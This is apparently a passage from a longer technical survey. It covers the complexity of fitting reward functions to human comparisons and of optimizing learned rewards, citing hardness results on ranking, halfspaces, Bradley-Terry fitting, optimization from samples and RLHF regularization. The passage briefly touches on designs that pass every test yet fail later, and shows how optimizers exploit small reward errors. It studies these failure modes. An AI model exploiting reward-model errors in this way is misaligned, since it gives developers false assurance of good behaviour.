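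Gillen is pessimistic mainly because many possible designs would pass every test and still fail later. But the number of such designs does not determine how likely training is to produce one, just as the number of possible faces without noses does not determine how often a network generates them. Gillen estimates the risk by imagining flaws and judging how plausible each one is. Gillen calls this a gut-level estimate and warns that searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk, while failing to imagine the right ones can hide it.

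## Is fitting a reward to human choices hard to approximate?

Complexity theorists have proved that two problems very close to reward learning are hard to approximate. In both, the input is a list of choices between outcomes, and the tolerance is the share of those choices that the reward function must predict. Unless P equals NP, no fast method always finds a reward function that agrees with 51% of the choices, even when one exists that agrees with 99%. Both problems also have easy versions, and whether a version is easy depends mostly on which pairs people compare and how their contradictory choices arise.

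### Ranking outcomes

Human choices form a graph with a dot for each outcome and an arrow from A to B whenever a person picks A over B. A developer who assumes nothing about the structure of people's values can give the outcomes any rewards, and only the order of those rewards affects the predicted choices. Fitting the reward function then means ranking the outcomes so that as many arrows as possible point from higher to lower. Complexity theorists call this the maximum acyclic subgraph problem, because a set of arrows can all agree with one ranking exactly when it contains no cycle.

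In six comparisons among four outcomes, a person might choose A over B, B over C, C over A, and each of A, B and C over D. The first three choices form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only the choice of C over A, so no ranking fits better. But B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D also contradict only one choice each. Each of these three rankings puts a different outcome first, so even a perfect solution to the fitting problem does not determine which plan a system should choose.

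Getting at least half the comparisons right is easy. Each comparison agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so the better of the two agrees with at least half. Getting all of them right is also easy if the choices contain no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A fast method repeatedly picks an outcome that has not lost to any other remaining outcome, places it next in the ranking and removes it. The method gets stuck only if every remaining outcome has lost to another remaining one. In that case there must be a cycle, because moving from each outcome to one that beat it eventually returns to an earlier outcome.

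The hard case is in between. In 2008, Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra, in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard*, proved that for every γ > 0, if Khot's conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of list of m comparisons:

1. Some ranking agrees with at least (1 − γ)m of them.
2. No ranking agrees with more than (1/2 + γ)m of them.

For 1,000 comparisons and a γ of 1%, the best ranking agrees with at least 990 comparisons in one kind of list and at most 510 in the other. Guruswami and colleagues start from a slightly different form of the conjecture, in which a good instance has a labelling that obeys every rule at almost all the nodes on one side of the network. They note that this form is equivalent to Khot's original, so the Unique Games theorem proves their assumption. Finding a ranking that agrees with 51% of the comparisons is therefore NP-hard, even when some ranking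 agrees with 99%. For any constant C, it is also NP-hard to find a ranking that contradicts at most C times as many comparisons as the best ranking does.

Earlier results that assumed only P ≠ NP were much weaker. Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner (2013), in *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ruled out approximation ratios above 14/15, and Amey Bhangale and Subhash Khot lowered the threshold to 2/3 in 2019.

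### Rating scales and longer rankings

The proof of the 2008 theorem relies on lists of comparisons that Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev had built. One full ranking agrees with every comparison in such a list, but no rating scale with a fixed number of levels can fit them well if the list is long enough. For example, if people give each outcome one to five stars, and a tie counts as half an agreement, then on a long enough list no assignment of stars agrees with more than 51% of the comparisons.

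Guruswami and colleagues replace each node of a unique game with a large group of outcomes, one for every sequence of R numbers, where R is the number of labels. Ranking a group by the number in one position agrees with nearly all the comparisons, and that position gives the node's label. If no position has much influence on a ranking, sorting the outcomes into a fixed number of levels barely changes how many comparisons the ranking agrees with, so it agrees with only about half of them. As in the Max-Cut proof, a ranking that does clearly better therefore gives labels for the unique game.

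Coarse ratings can still be useful. *On the Approximability of Digraph Ordering* (Kenkre, Pandit and colleagues, 2015) gives a fast method for fitting ratings on a scale with k levels, where a tie does not count as agreeing with a comparison. The resulting rating agrees with at least half as many comparisons as the best rating on the same scale. Assigning one to five stars at random guarantees only 40% as many as the best five-star rating.

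Labellers often rank several responses at once instead of comparing two. *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard*, a 2011 paper by Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, covers every kind of question about the order of a fixed number of items. Suppose people rank responses in fours, and some overall ranking reproduces 99% of their answers exactly. A random order reproduces one answer in 24. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to find a ranking that does noticeably better than that. Under the same conjecture, it is NP-hard even to find one that gets the top response of each four right noticeably more than a quarter of the time.

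Answers to some questions about three items are difficult to fit even when they are consistent. If people report only which of three outcomes lies between the other two, a random order satisfies a third of their answers on average. When some order satisfies every answer, a method by Chor and Sudan is guaranteed to find one that satisfies at least half. *Approximation algorithms for satisfiable and nearly satisfiable ordering CSPs* (2026) identifies other three-item questions on which its method cannot beat a random order.

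*Streaming approximation resistance of every ordering CSP* (2021) proves a limit that holds whether or not P equals NP. It applies to methods that read the comparisons once, using memory that grows more slowly than the number of outcomes. No such method can distinguish lists that some ranking fits almost perfectly from lists where no ranking fits noticeably more than half of the comparisons. Developers can easily avoid this limit, since storing even one number per outcome exceeds that amount of memory.

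### Comparisons that are easier to rank

The ranking theorem rules out any fixed advantage over half, but not an advantage that shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. Guruswami and colleagues describe a fast method whose ranking of n outcomes contradicts at most C · log n · log log n times as many comparisons as the best ranking, for some constant C. For 1,000 outcomes, log n · log log n is about 13, so if C were 1 and the best ranking contradicted 1% of the comparisons, the method's ranking would contradict at most about 13%. Under the same assumptions, the guarantee would reach 50%, no better than a coin toss, only at around 39 million outcomes.

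Ranking is also easier when each outcome appears in few comparisons. If none appears in more than three, a method by Newman reaches 8/9 of the best possible agreement. For a larger limit B, *Local Search is Better than Random Assignment for Bounded Occurrence Ordering k-CSPs* (2012) analyzes a routine that starts from a random ranking and repeatedly moves one outcome to its best position. The routine achieves a fraction of the greatest possible improvement over a random ranking, and that fraction depends on B but not on the number of outcomes.

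At the other extreme, people might compare every pair. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in *How to Rank with Few Errors* (2007) that a fast method can then come within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest possible contradictions, for any fixed ε > 0. Finding the exact minimum remains NP-hard. The approximation is easier here because an outcome's comparisons with a random sample of the others show roughly where it belongs in the ranking, while a hard list leaves out most of the pairs that would help.

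Comparing every pair of 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 questions. Nir Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. For n outcomes, the method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest contradictions using a number of questions proportional to n · log⁵n / ε⁶. This is far below the number of pairs when n is large, but for 1,000 outcomes log⁵n alone is over 15,000, so the formula exceeds the number of pairs unless its constant is very small.

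Random mistakes are much easier to deal with than carefully placed ones. Suppose people compare each pair of 1,000 outcomes once and choose correctly 75% of the time, independently for each pair. Ranking the outcomes by their number of wins typically places each one within about 27 positions of where it belongs, because neighbours in the true ranking differ by half a win on average and chance shifts each count by about 14 wins.

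Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel get a better result in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2008) by assuming that each answer is independently correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ. With high probability, their method finds the ranking that agrees with the most answers, in time at most n to a power of order 1/γ⁴. That ranking puts outcomes only a constant number of positions away from their true places on average, however many outcomes there are. The exponent makes the method impractical when γ is small, but the result shows that many contradictions do not by themselves make ranking hard, since up to nearly half of the answers can be wrong in this setting. On the hard lists, 1% of contradictory choices is enough to make ranking hard because those choices are placed in the worst possible way.

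### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

A reward function needs structure to generalize, because a ranking of past outcomes gives no information about new ones. For example, if each response of a language model appears in only one comparison, the comparisons form no cycles, so a ranking can fit them all perfectly, but it won't help score the next response.

The simplest structure is a weighted sum of known features. Let φ(A) be the list of plan A's features and w the list of weights. A choice of A over B fits the reward function if

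w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

The weights define a flat boundary in the space of feature differences, and each side of it is a halfspace. A choice fits if its feature difference falls on the correct side. When some weights fit every choice, linear programming finds such weights quickly. When none do, finding the best weights is a case of agnostic learning of halfspaces, where "agnostic" means assuming nothing about why some of the data do not fit.

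In the standard halfspace problem, the data are points labelled plus or minus, and the boundary need not pass through the origin. Any such data can be rewritten as comparisons by treating each point as a plan that people either accept or reject in favour of doing nothing. Every plan also gets one extra feature, "acts at all", whose weight sets the threshold for acceptance. A reward function then agrees with a choice exactly when the corresponding halfspace labels the point correctly, so hardness results for halfspaces also apply to fitting reward functions.

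Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved the main hardness result in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the points correctly, even if some halfspace labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. The proof assumes only that P ≠ NP, so it does not depend on the Unique Games theorem. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result, in a version that Feldman and colleagues note holds even if every feature is yes-or-no.

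Feldman and colleagues first prove that it is hard to find a solution that satisfies a fraction ε of a set of linear equations over the real numbers, even if some solution satisfies a fraction 1 − ε. They then replace each equation a · w = b with two halfspace conditions, a · w > b − t and a · w < b + t, where t is a small margin. Both conditions hold if the equation does, and exactly one holds if the equation fails by more than t. Weights that satisfy almost no equations therefore meet about half the conditions, which is why the hardness threshold is one half.

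Fitting a weighted sum to people's choices can be hard even when a much simpler rule explains almost all of them. Suppose people accept a plan whenever it has every feature on a list, such as being safe, legal and affordable, and this rule explains 99% of their decisions. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a weighted sum that agrees with even 51% of the decisions is still NP-hard in general. The hard cases may involve long lists of required features. If only three of 1,000 features were required, a computer could try all 166 million or so combinations.

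Richer reward functions do not avoid the problem either. In *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, Bhattacharyya et al. let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree d, so it can depend on combinations of up to d features. They prove that even when a weighted sum of the features fits nearly all the data, it is NP-hard to find a degree-d polynomial that fits noticeably more than half of it.

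### Predictors of any form

These results apply when the learner must output a rule from a stated class, which is called proper learning, or from a somewhat larger class. Developers usually do not care about the form of a reward function as long as it predicts choices. In improper learning, the learner may output any rule that can be evaluated quickly, such as a neural network. For choices between a plan and doing nothing, any such rule gives a reward function that scores plans the rule accepts 1, plans it rejects −1 and doing nothing 0.

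NP-hardness proofs do not carry over easily to this setting. In proper learning, the weights that the learner outputs are a solution to the original puzzle, but an arbitrary predictor may contain no solution that anyone could read off. Proofs about improper learning use prediction itself as a test:

1. Take data in which either a weighted sum fits almost all the labels or the labels are independent coin flips.
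2. Train the learner on a small part of the data and test its predictions on the rest.
3. If the labels are coin flips, no learner can predict them noticeably better than chance. Success on the test therefore shows that the data have structure.

If no fast method can tell the two sorts of data apart, no fast learner can beat chance in every case where a good weighted sum exists. This argument requires a problem that is hard on typical random instances, and no one has derived such hardness from P ≠ NP.

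*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) uses random versions of Håstad's equations with K variables in each. It assumes that no fast method can distinguish random systems, where the best assignment satisfies about half the equations, from systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all of them. Under this assumption, even if some halfspace has an error rate below a chosen constant, however small, no fast learner can guarantee an error rate of 1/2 − 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of features and c is any positive constant. The same holds if the best halfspace classifies nearly all the points by a clear margin.

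Several large families of algorithms provably fail on such systems, which is some evidence for this assumption, but similar assumptions have failed before. An earlier paper by Daniely and two colleagues relied on a more speculative assumption, which other researchers refuted about a year later. Daniely also proves a version of the result that needs no unproven assumption, for learners that see the data only through estimated averages. Most known learning algorithms can work this way.

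Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reaches nearly the same conclusion from an assumption that cryptographers already use. The assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One standard problem is to estimate the distance from a grid point to its nearest neighbour to within a factor that is a fixed power of the number of dimensions. Tiegel assumes that even methods that take sub-exponential time cannot solve this problem, which is more than P ≠ NP implies.

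In Tiegel's hard data, the points form thin parallel layers, and the labels alternate from one layer to the next. Given the direction of the layers, one can write a polynomial that changes sign between them. This polynomial is a weighted sum of features if every product of coordinates counts as a feature. Without the direction, the points appear to have no structure and the labels look random. Finding the direction would solve the lattice problem.

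Recent work has come closer to proving the lattice assumption but has not proved it. *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* (2026) cites a proof that approximating the shortest distance in a lattice to within any constant factor is NP-hard. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes hardness up to a fixed power of the dimension, but for the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given target. Tiegel needs hardness up to a power of the dimension for the shortest-distance problem. The case against neural network predictors therefore depends on a stronger assumption than the case against weighted sums.

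### Noisy labels and well-spread features

How much noise a fast learner can tolerate depends on what produces the noise. Feldman and colleagues note that fast methods can learn halfspaces when each choice is reversed independently with the same probability, below one half. In agnostic learning, an adversary may decide which choices to reverse.

Massart noise falls between the two. Each choice has its own chance of being reversed, which is never above some limit η below one half. Fast methods can reach an error rate of about η, but the best halfspace may do much better. If η is 30% but people make mistakes only on a few difficult comparisons, the best halfspace might be wrong 1% of the time, while the fast method's guarantee stays at about 30%. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee an error below a fixed fraction of η, even when the best halfspace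 has a tiny error rate. They assume that learning with errors, the problem of solving large systems of slightly inaccurate equations in modular arithmetic, takes close to exponential time. The hardness of this problem follows from that of the lattice problems.

The problem is also easier when the features follow certain distributions. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2005) gives a method for points that are spread evenly over all combinations of yes-or-no features, or that follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. For any constant ε, the method comes within ε of the best halfspace's error rate in polynomial time, even if an adversary chose the labels. It fits a polynomial to the labels and uses the polynomial's sign to make predictions.

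A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. For bell-curve data with M features, the running time is M to a power of order 1/ε². With 1,000 features and an ε of 0.1, M^(1/ε²) is 10³⁰⁰. Tiegel proves that, if the lattice assumption holds, the exponent must grow almost this fast for any method as ε shrinks.

### What the Bradley-Terry fit avoids

Developers fit linear rewards to thousands of comparisons every day without running into these barriers, because the Bradley-Terry fit minimizes a total penalty instead of maximizing the number of choices that the reward function gets right. Each choice adds a penalty of ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward of the chosen plan minus the reward of the rejected one. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the total penalty is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get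 stuck above the lowest level.

If the Bradley-Terry model describes people correctly and the comparisons cover all the features, the fit approaches the true weights as the data grow. Otherwise, the fit may agree with very few choices even when other weights agree with nearly all of them. Suppose the only feature is how many minutes a plan saves. In 99 comparisons the plans differ by one minute, and people choose the faster one. In the last comparison they differ by 200 minutes, and someone picks the slower plan by mistake. The fitted weight is then negative, so it agrees only with the mistaken choice, although any positive weight would agree with the other 99.

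Any positive weight agrees with 99 of the 100 choices. But at a weight of zero, a small increase in the weight lowers the penalty for the 99 ordinary comparisons at a rate of 1/2 each, or 49.5 in total, and raises the penalty for the mistaken one at a rate of 100. The best fit therefore has a negative weight, so it favours slow plans and agrees with only one choice in 100.

A developer could prevent this particular failure by capping large differences, but no fast correction works for every dataset unless P equals NP. If a fast correction could always turn the fit into weights that agree with more than 51% of the choices whenever some weights agree with 99%, it would solve Feldman and colleagues' gap problem, which would imply that P equals NP.

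However, a developer should not always want the reward that agrees with the most choices. In the four-outcome example, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C equal rewards and puts D as far below them as possible. It confidently predicts only three of the six choices and gives even odds for the other three. For people whose choices really do form a cycle, that seems a better description than an arbitrary pick from the three best rankings.

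Convexity also depends on the developer fixing the features in advance. A neural network reward model learns its own features, so the penalty is not convex in the network's parameters.

### Purchases and designed rewards

Economists faced a similar fitting problem long before reward models. If a shopper buys apples when pears are cheaper, and on another day buys pears when apples are cheaper, no single ranking of the two explains both purchases. Testing whether a set of purchases is consistent is easy, but real shoppers usually fail the test, so economists measure how inconsistent the purchases are.

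Bart Smeulders and colleagues (2014) found in *Goodness-of-Fit Measures for Revealed Preference Tests* that the difficulty depends on the measure of fit. Under Afriat's index, an alternative counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e for which the contradictions disappear. A fast method computes it exactly. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest consistent set of purchases. The paper shows that, unless P equals NP, no fast method approximates this index to within a factor of n^(1−δ) for n purchases and any δ > 0. With 1,000 purchases and a δ of 0.1, that factor is about 500.

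This sounds much worse than the ranking result, in which a factor of 2 is always achievable, but it comes from cases where even the largest consistent set is a small part of the data. Suppose all the contradictions are between pairs of purchases and the largest consistent set contains 99% of the purchases. A developer can pick any contradictory pair, discard both purchases, and repeat until no such pairs remain. As in the camera-placing problem, this discards at most twice as many purchases as necessary, so at least 98% remain. This method does not work for contradictions that appear only in longer circles.

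Developers sometimes state rules instead of collecting choices. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who wants to change an existing reward function as little as possible so that every near-optimal policy avoids certain forbidden actions and still performs well by the original reward. Making the system adopt one particular policy is computationally easier. But if the designer will accept any policy that avoids the forbidden actions, even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard. With two permitted actions in each of 30 situations, there are already over a billion acceptable policies, and the size of the change needed may depend on which one the designer targets.

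The hardness comes from minimizing the cost. Finding a reward function that rules out the forbidden actions is easy if a permitted action is always available and the designer can put an arbitrarily large penalty on each forbidden one. Banihashem and colleagues use local search on an easier substitute for the original objective, and get useful results in simulations.

In the table, "hard" means that, if the assumption holds, no polynomial-time method succeeds on every input. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists under the stated conditions, even if it is too slow in practice.

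| Fitting task | Assumption | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, no circular choices | None | Agree with every choice | Fast |
| Ranking, arbitrary comparisons | P ≠ NP, using the Unique Games theorem | Agree with 51% when 99% is possible | Hard |
| Ranking, every pair compared | None | Within a factor 1 + ε of the fewest contradictions | Fast |
| Ranking, every pair compared, random mistakes | Independent answers, each correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ | Fewest contradictions, with high probability | Fast |
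| Weighted features, output a weighted sum | P ≠ NP | Agree with 51% when 99% is possible | Hard |
| Weighted features, output any predictor | Random equations or lattice problems are hard | Agree with 51% when 99% is possible | Hard |
| Weighted features, equal chance of reversal | Independent reversals, chance below 1/2 | Close to the true halfspace | Fast |
| Weighted features, Massart noise | Learning with errors is hard | Error far below the limit η | Hard |
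| Weighted features, bell-curve data | None about the labels | Error within a constant ε of the best | Fast |
| Bradley-Terry fit, known features | None | Lowest total penalty, whatever the agreement | Fast |
| Largest consistent set of purchases | P ≠ NP | Within a factor n^(1−δ) | Hard |
| Cheapest change that rules out forbidden actions | P ≠ NP | Approximately lowest cost | Hard |

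## Can a reward that predicts well be optimized well?

Even if a learned reward accurately predicts the true reward for almost every plan from the same source as the training data, the developer may be unable to find a good plan. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies how to choose a near-best plan when the only information about the true reward is its values on randomly drawn plans. It shows that a natural family of reward functions is easy to predict from such samples but impossible to optimize from them.

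### Coverage functions

Suppose a planner can open clinics at up to k of n possible sites. The value of a set of sites is the number of people within reach of at least one clinic, so a person near two clinics counts once. Functions like this are called coverage functions, whether or not they weight people differently.

Coverage functions are easy to predict. For any constant ε > 0 and any source of random sets, a polynomial number of samples is enough to build a predictor within a factor of 1 − ε of the true value on almost all new sets from that source. Coverage functions are also easy to optimize if the planner can query the value of any set. A greedy method that picks k sites, each time adding the one that raises the value most, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best value, so after k steps at most (1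 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap is left, which is always below 37%.

But Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution the samples come from. For coverage functions in general, no method can guarantee a fraction n^(−1/5+ε). If the number of people is at most a fixed power of n, the limit is 2^(−Ω(√log n)). Here Ω stands for an unspecified positive constant times the expression in brackets. This limit also shrinks to zero as n grows, but more slowly than any power of n.

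The theorem places no limit on computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. It also covers methods that choose a plan directly from the data without fitting a reward function.

### Good, bad and masking elements

The proof hides one good group of sites among many bad ones. In a simplified version with clinics, two groups can look the same in small samples and differ enormously in large ones. In the good group, every site reaches the same town of 1,000 people, plus a village of 1,000 that no other site reaches. Each bad group serves a single population of 4,000. Any site in it reaches half of them, and each further site adds half of the people the others miss.

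| Clinics in one group | People reached, good group | People reached, bad group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 3,875 |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 4,000 |

Suppose a planner can open 1,000 clinics across ten groups of 1,000 sites each, and only one group is good. Opening all the clinics in the good group reaches 1,001,000 people. If the planner cannot tell which group is good, no plan does better on average than opening 100 clinics in each group, which reaches 137,000 people, or 14% of the maximum. With more and larger groups, this percentage falls towards zero.

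In this version, the values match for up to two clinics per group. Balkanski and colleagues extend the match to log log n clinics by combining several populations that fill up at different rates. They solve a system of linear equations to find the right combination.

The groups together make up only a tiny part of the n sites. All the other sites are masking elements. The proof divides everyone into about n^(3/5) thin slices, and each masking site reaches one slice, chosen at random. What a sample reveals then depends on its size:

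- A set of up to roughly n^(3/5) sites almost never includes more than log log n sites from any one group, so its value would be the same whichever group was good.
- A larger set almost always includes enough masking sites to reach everybody. Its value is then the total population, whichever group is good.

Masking sites cannot replace the good group, because the planner can open only about n^(2/5) clinics, and that many masking sites reach only about an n^(−1/5) fraction of the people.

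The planner may be able to use the samples to work out which sites belong together and to predict the value of nearly every new sample. The samples do not reveal which group is good, but the planner does not need to know that to predict well. Choosing a different sampling distribution does not help, because for any distribution, almost every random assignment of sites to groups hides the good one. In the simplified version, a planner who knew the groups and could ask questions would need only ten, because three sites from the same group have a value of 4,000 if the group is good and 3,500 if it is bad.

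Some reward functions avoid this problem. If the value of a set is the sum of the values of its elements, the planner can estimate each element's value by comparing the average value of samples with and without it. When each element enters a sample independently, this method gets arbitrarily close to the best value. The guarantee weakens gradually as elements overlap more. Balkanski and colleagues measure the overlap by the curvature c, which is 0 if every element adds its full value whatever else the set contains, and 1 if some element can become worthless. The best possible guarantee is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the best value, which is 40% when c is one half.

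Accuracy everywhere is sufficient for optimization but not necessary. For example, if a set is worth as much as its best element, any random set of the permitted size that includes the top element is optimal. The planner can then return the best sample without knowing the values of the poorer elements.

### Minimizing harm from samples

Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, prove a similar result for minimizing a cost. A function of sets is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an element adds no more to a set than to any of its subsets. Coverage functions are one example. A method that can query any set can minimize a submodular function exactly in polynomial time.

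In a small example of one of their constructions, a machine has 400 switches and its harm ranges from 0 to 1. Twenty of the switches are safety switches, which work only if all twenty are on. If any of them is off, the harm is 1/2 plus 1/800 for each switch that is on. If all twenty are on, the harm is 1/800 for each of the other switches that is on. The best setting has only the safety switches on and does no harm.

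A random setting has all twenty safety switches on with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A developer who observes 1,000 random settings has about a 99.9% chance of never seeing such a setting. The natural fit (1/2 plus 1/800 for each switch that is on) then agrees with all the data, and its average error over random settings is about one in two million. But under this fit, the best setting is everything off, which causes harm of 1/2, so the regret is half the scale. Without knowing which switches are the safety switches, the best the developer can do is turn everything on, which causes harm of 0.475.

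That example assumes that the samples are uniformly random. To cover every distribution, Balkanski and Singer again add masking elements. They prove that no method can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 − o(1) from polynomially many samples, where o(1) shrinks to zero as the number of elements grows. A coin toss between choosing everything and choosing nothing uses no data and has an expected error of at most 1/2, so the samples are practically worthless in the worst case.

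The same limit of 1/2 applies to convex functions, which are normally the easiest to minimize. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (2017) proves that the number of samples needed for any useful guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for functions that are easy to predict.

### How small the average error must be

These theorems concern every method that learns from samples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a learned reward with a given average error and examines how much regret it can cause. The paper proves that for a data distribution that covers everything, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret.

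These two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the distribution. For a single choice between plans with true rewards from 0 to 1, let p be the probability of the plan that appears least often in the data. Each plan contributes at least p times its error to the average error ε, so the errors on any two plans add up to at most ε/p. The regret is at most the sum of the errors on the best plan and the chosen one, and so also at most ε/p.

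If the rarest plan makes up 1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.1. But if a worthless plan makes up only one in 2,000 cases, an average error of about 0.0005 can make it rank first, as in the million-plan example, giving a regret of 1. Three hundred yes-or-no decisions generate more than 10⁹⁰ plans. Even if the data covered them all equally, this argument would guarantee a regret below 0.1 only if the average error were below about 10⁻⁹¹.

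Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist with regularization, which penalizes the system for departing from its original behaviour, as is common in RLHF. Under the usual penalty, the system picks each response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r̂/λ), where r̂ is the learned reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every response has true and learned rewards of 1, except for one bad response with a true reward of 0, a learned reward of 2.84 and an original probability of one in a million. The average error over the system's original behaviour is less than 0.000003, yet the regularized system picks the bad response 99% of the time.

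The penalty helps against smaller errors. If the bad response had a learned reward of 1.5, it would still rank first, but the system would pick it only about once in 6,700 attempts. The regret bound for a system that always takes the top-scoring plan does not reflect this difference.

### Small errors everywhere can defeat the search

If the learned reward is within e of the true reward for every plan, a system that picks the plan with the highest learned reward has regret at most 2e. But Singer and Vondrák show in *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* that small errors can make that plan practically impossible to find when the system can only query the learned reward one plan at a time.

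Suppose a plan sets 100,000 dials, each to a value between 0 and 1. Half of the dials, chosen at random, are helpful and the rest are harmful. The true reward is 1/2, plus 1/100,000 times the total setting of the helpful dials, minus 1/100,000 times that of the harmful ones. The best plan turns the helpful dials fully up and the others off, for a reward of 1. The learned reward equals the true reward, except that it is 1/2 whenever the true reward is within 0.05 of 1/2. The uniform error is therefore 0.05.

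A plan chosen without knowing which dials are helpful will almost always turn up helpful and harmful dials about equally. Singer and Vondrák's bound implies that the chance that a given plan has a learned reward other than 1/2 is below two in a billion billion. An answer of 1/2 doesn't help the system choose its next query, so after a billion queries the chance that it has learned anything is still below two in a billion. The plan it then chooses has a true reward of at most 0.55, so the regret is at least 0.45.

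This does not contradict the limit of 2e, which is 0.1 here. The learned reward is exact for the best plan, so a system that found the plan with the highest learned reward would have no regret. The loss comes from the search, which ends at a plan with a learned reward of 1/2 when the maximum is 1. With this shortfall of s = 1/2, the more general bound 2e + s allows a loss of up to 0.6.

More computing power helps only if the system can use it to examine the learned reward itself. A developer who could read the formula in the example would see at once which dials are helpful. Developers have access to the parameters of a neural network reward model, but finding its highest-scoring input may still be hard. The theorem applies most directly when the system has to ask a person or run an experiment to evaluate each plan.

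How small the errors must be depends on the number of dimensions. Turning one dial all the way changes the true reward by only 0.00001, so an error of 0.05 hides its effect. Singer and Vondrák prove that in n dimensions, errors only slightly larger than 1/√n can make any search fail unless it uses exponentially many queries. They cite a method by Belloni and colleagues that succeeds with polynomially many queries when the errors are at most of order 1/n. These are worst-case errors. If each query had an independent random error, the system could often average the errors away by querying many nearby plans.

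Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, find similar thresholds for choosing k out of n elements. Each set's score may differ from its true value by at most a fraction ε of that value. If ε can be somewhat larger than 1/√n, no method with polynomially many queries can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value. For coverage functions, the same is true once ε is somewhat larger than n^(−1/3). The greedy method still works if ε is well below 1/k, but can fail when ε is larger.

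An example adapted from Horel and Singer shows how the greedy algorithm fails. A buyer may choose 1,000 items. Fifty are worth 2 each, thousands are worth 1 each, and thousands more are worth 0.001 each. The greedy algorithm first picks the fifty best, for a total of 100. After that, an error of less than 1% can hide the gain from adding any item worth 1 and make items worth 0.001 look better. The algorithm ends with a total of about 101, although 1,050 was possible. Scoring each item separately and taking the top 1,000 would have avoided the problem. Horel and Singer prove that this method works well whenever the curvature is low, even with a constant error.

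### When a weighted sum is almost right

Reward models are often weighted sums of features, but the true reward is rarely exactly such a sum. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) suppose that some weighted sum of d known features is within ε of the true reward on every plan. The learner does not know the weights and has to find a good plan by querying true rewards.

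If the best weighted sum has uniform error ε, the learner can fit one with uniform error at most ε(1 + √(2d)), using at most about 4d · log log d well-chosen queries. Choosing the plan that scores highest under the fitted sum then loses at most twice the fitted sum's error. This is the same limit of 2e, but e is the error of the fitted reward, which may be much larger than ε.

For example, suppose ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and there are 10,000 features. With about 89,000 queries, the learner can find a plan within 0.285 of the best. If it knew the best weighted sum, it could find a plan within 0.002. But Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some sets of plans, guaranteeing a loss below 0.002 takes more than 10¹³⁵ queries.

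This is because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose each plan's feature list points in a different one of these directions, and one plan is worth 1 while all the others are worth 0. If the weights point in the same direction as the valuable plan's features, the weighted sum is 1 for that plan and within ε of 0 for every other plan. The features therefore satisfy the assumption whichever plan is valuable, and the learner has to try about half of the plans on average to find it.

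Ordinary prediction avoids the factor of √d. Lattimore and colleagues point out that with N random samples, the average squared error of the fit is of order d/N + ε², so with enough data the average error is about ε. The factor appears only in the largest error, and an optimizer can choose the point where that error occurs. For decisions over many steps with discount factor γ, they guarantee a loss of at most order ε√d/(1 − γ)².

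### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

An optimizer examines only some of the possible plans, so it may be enough for the learned reward to be accurate on those. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, prove this for three optimization methods. (They quote the limit for coverage functions as 2^(−Ω(√n)), without the logarithm. That version cannot be right, because Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer also give a method that guarantees about n^(−1/4) with suitable samples.)

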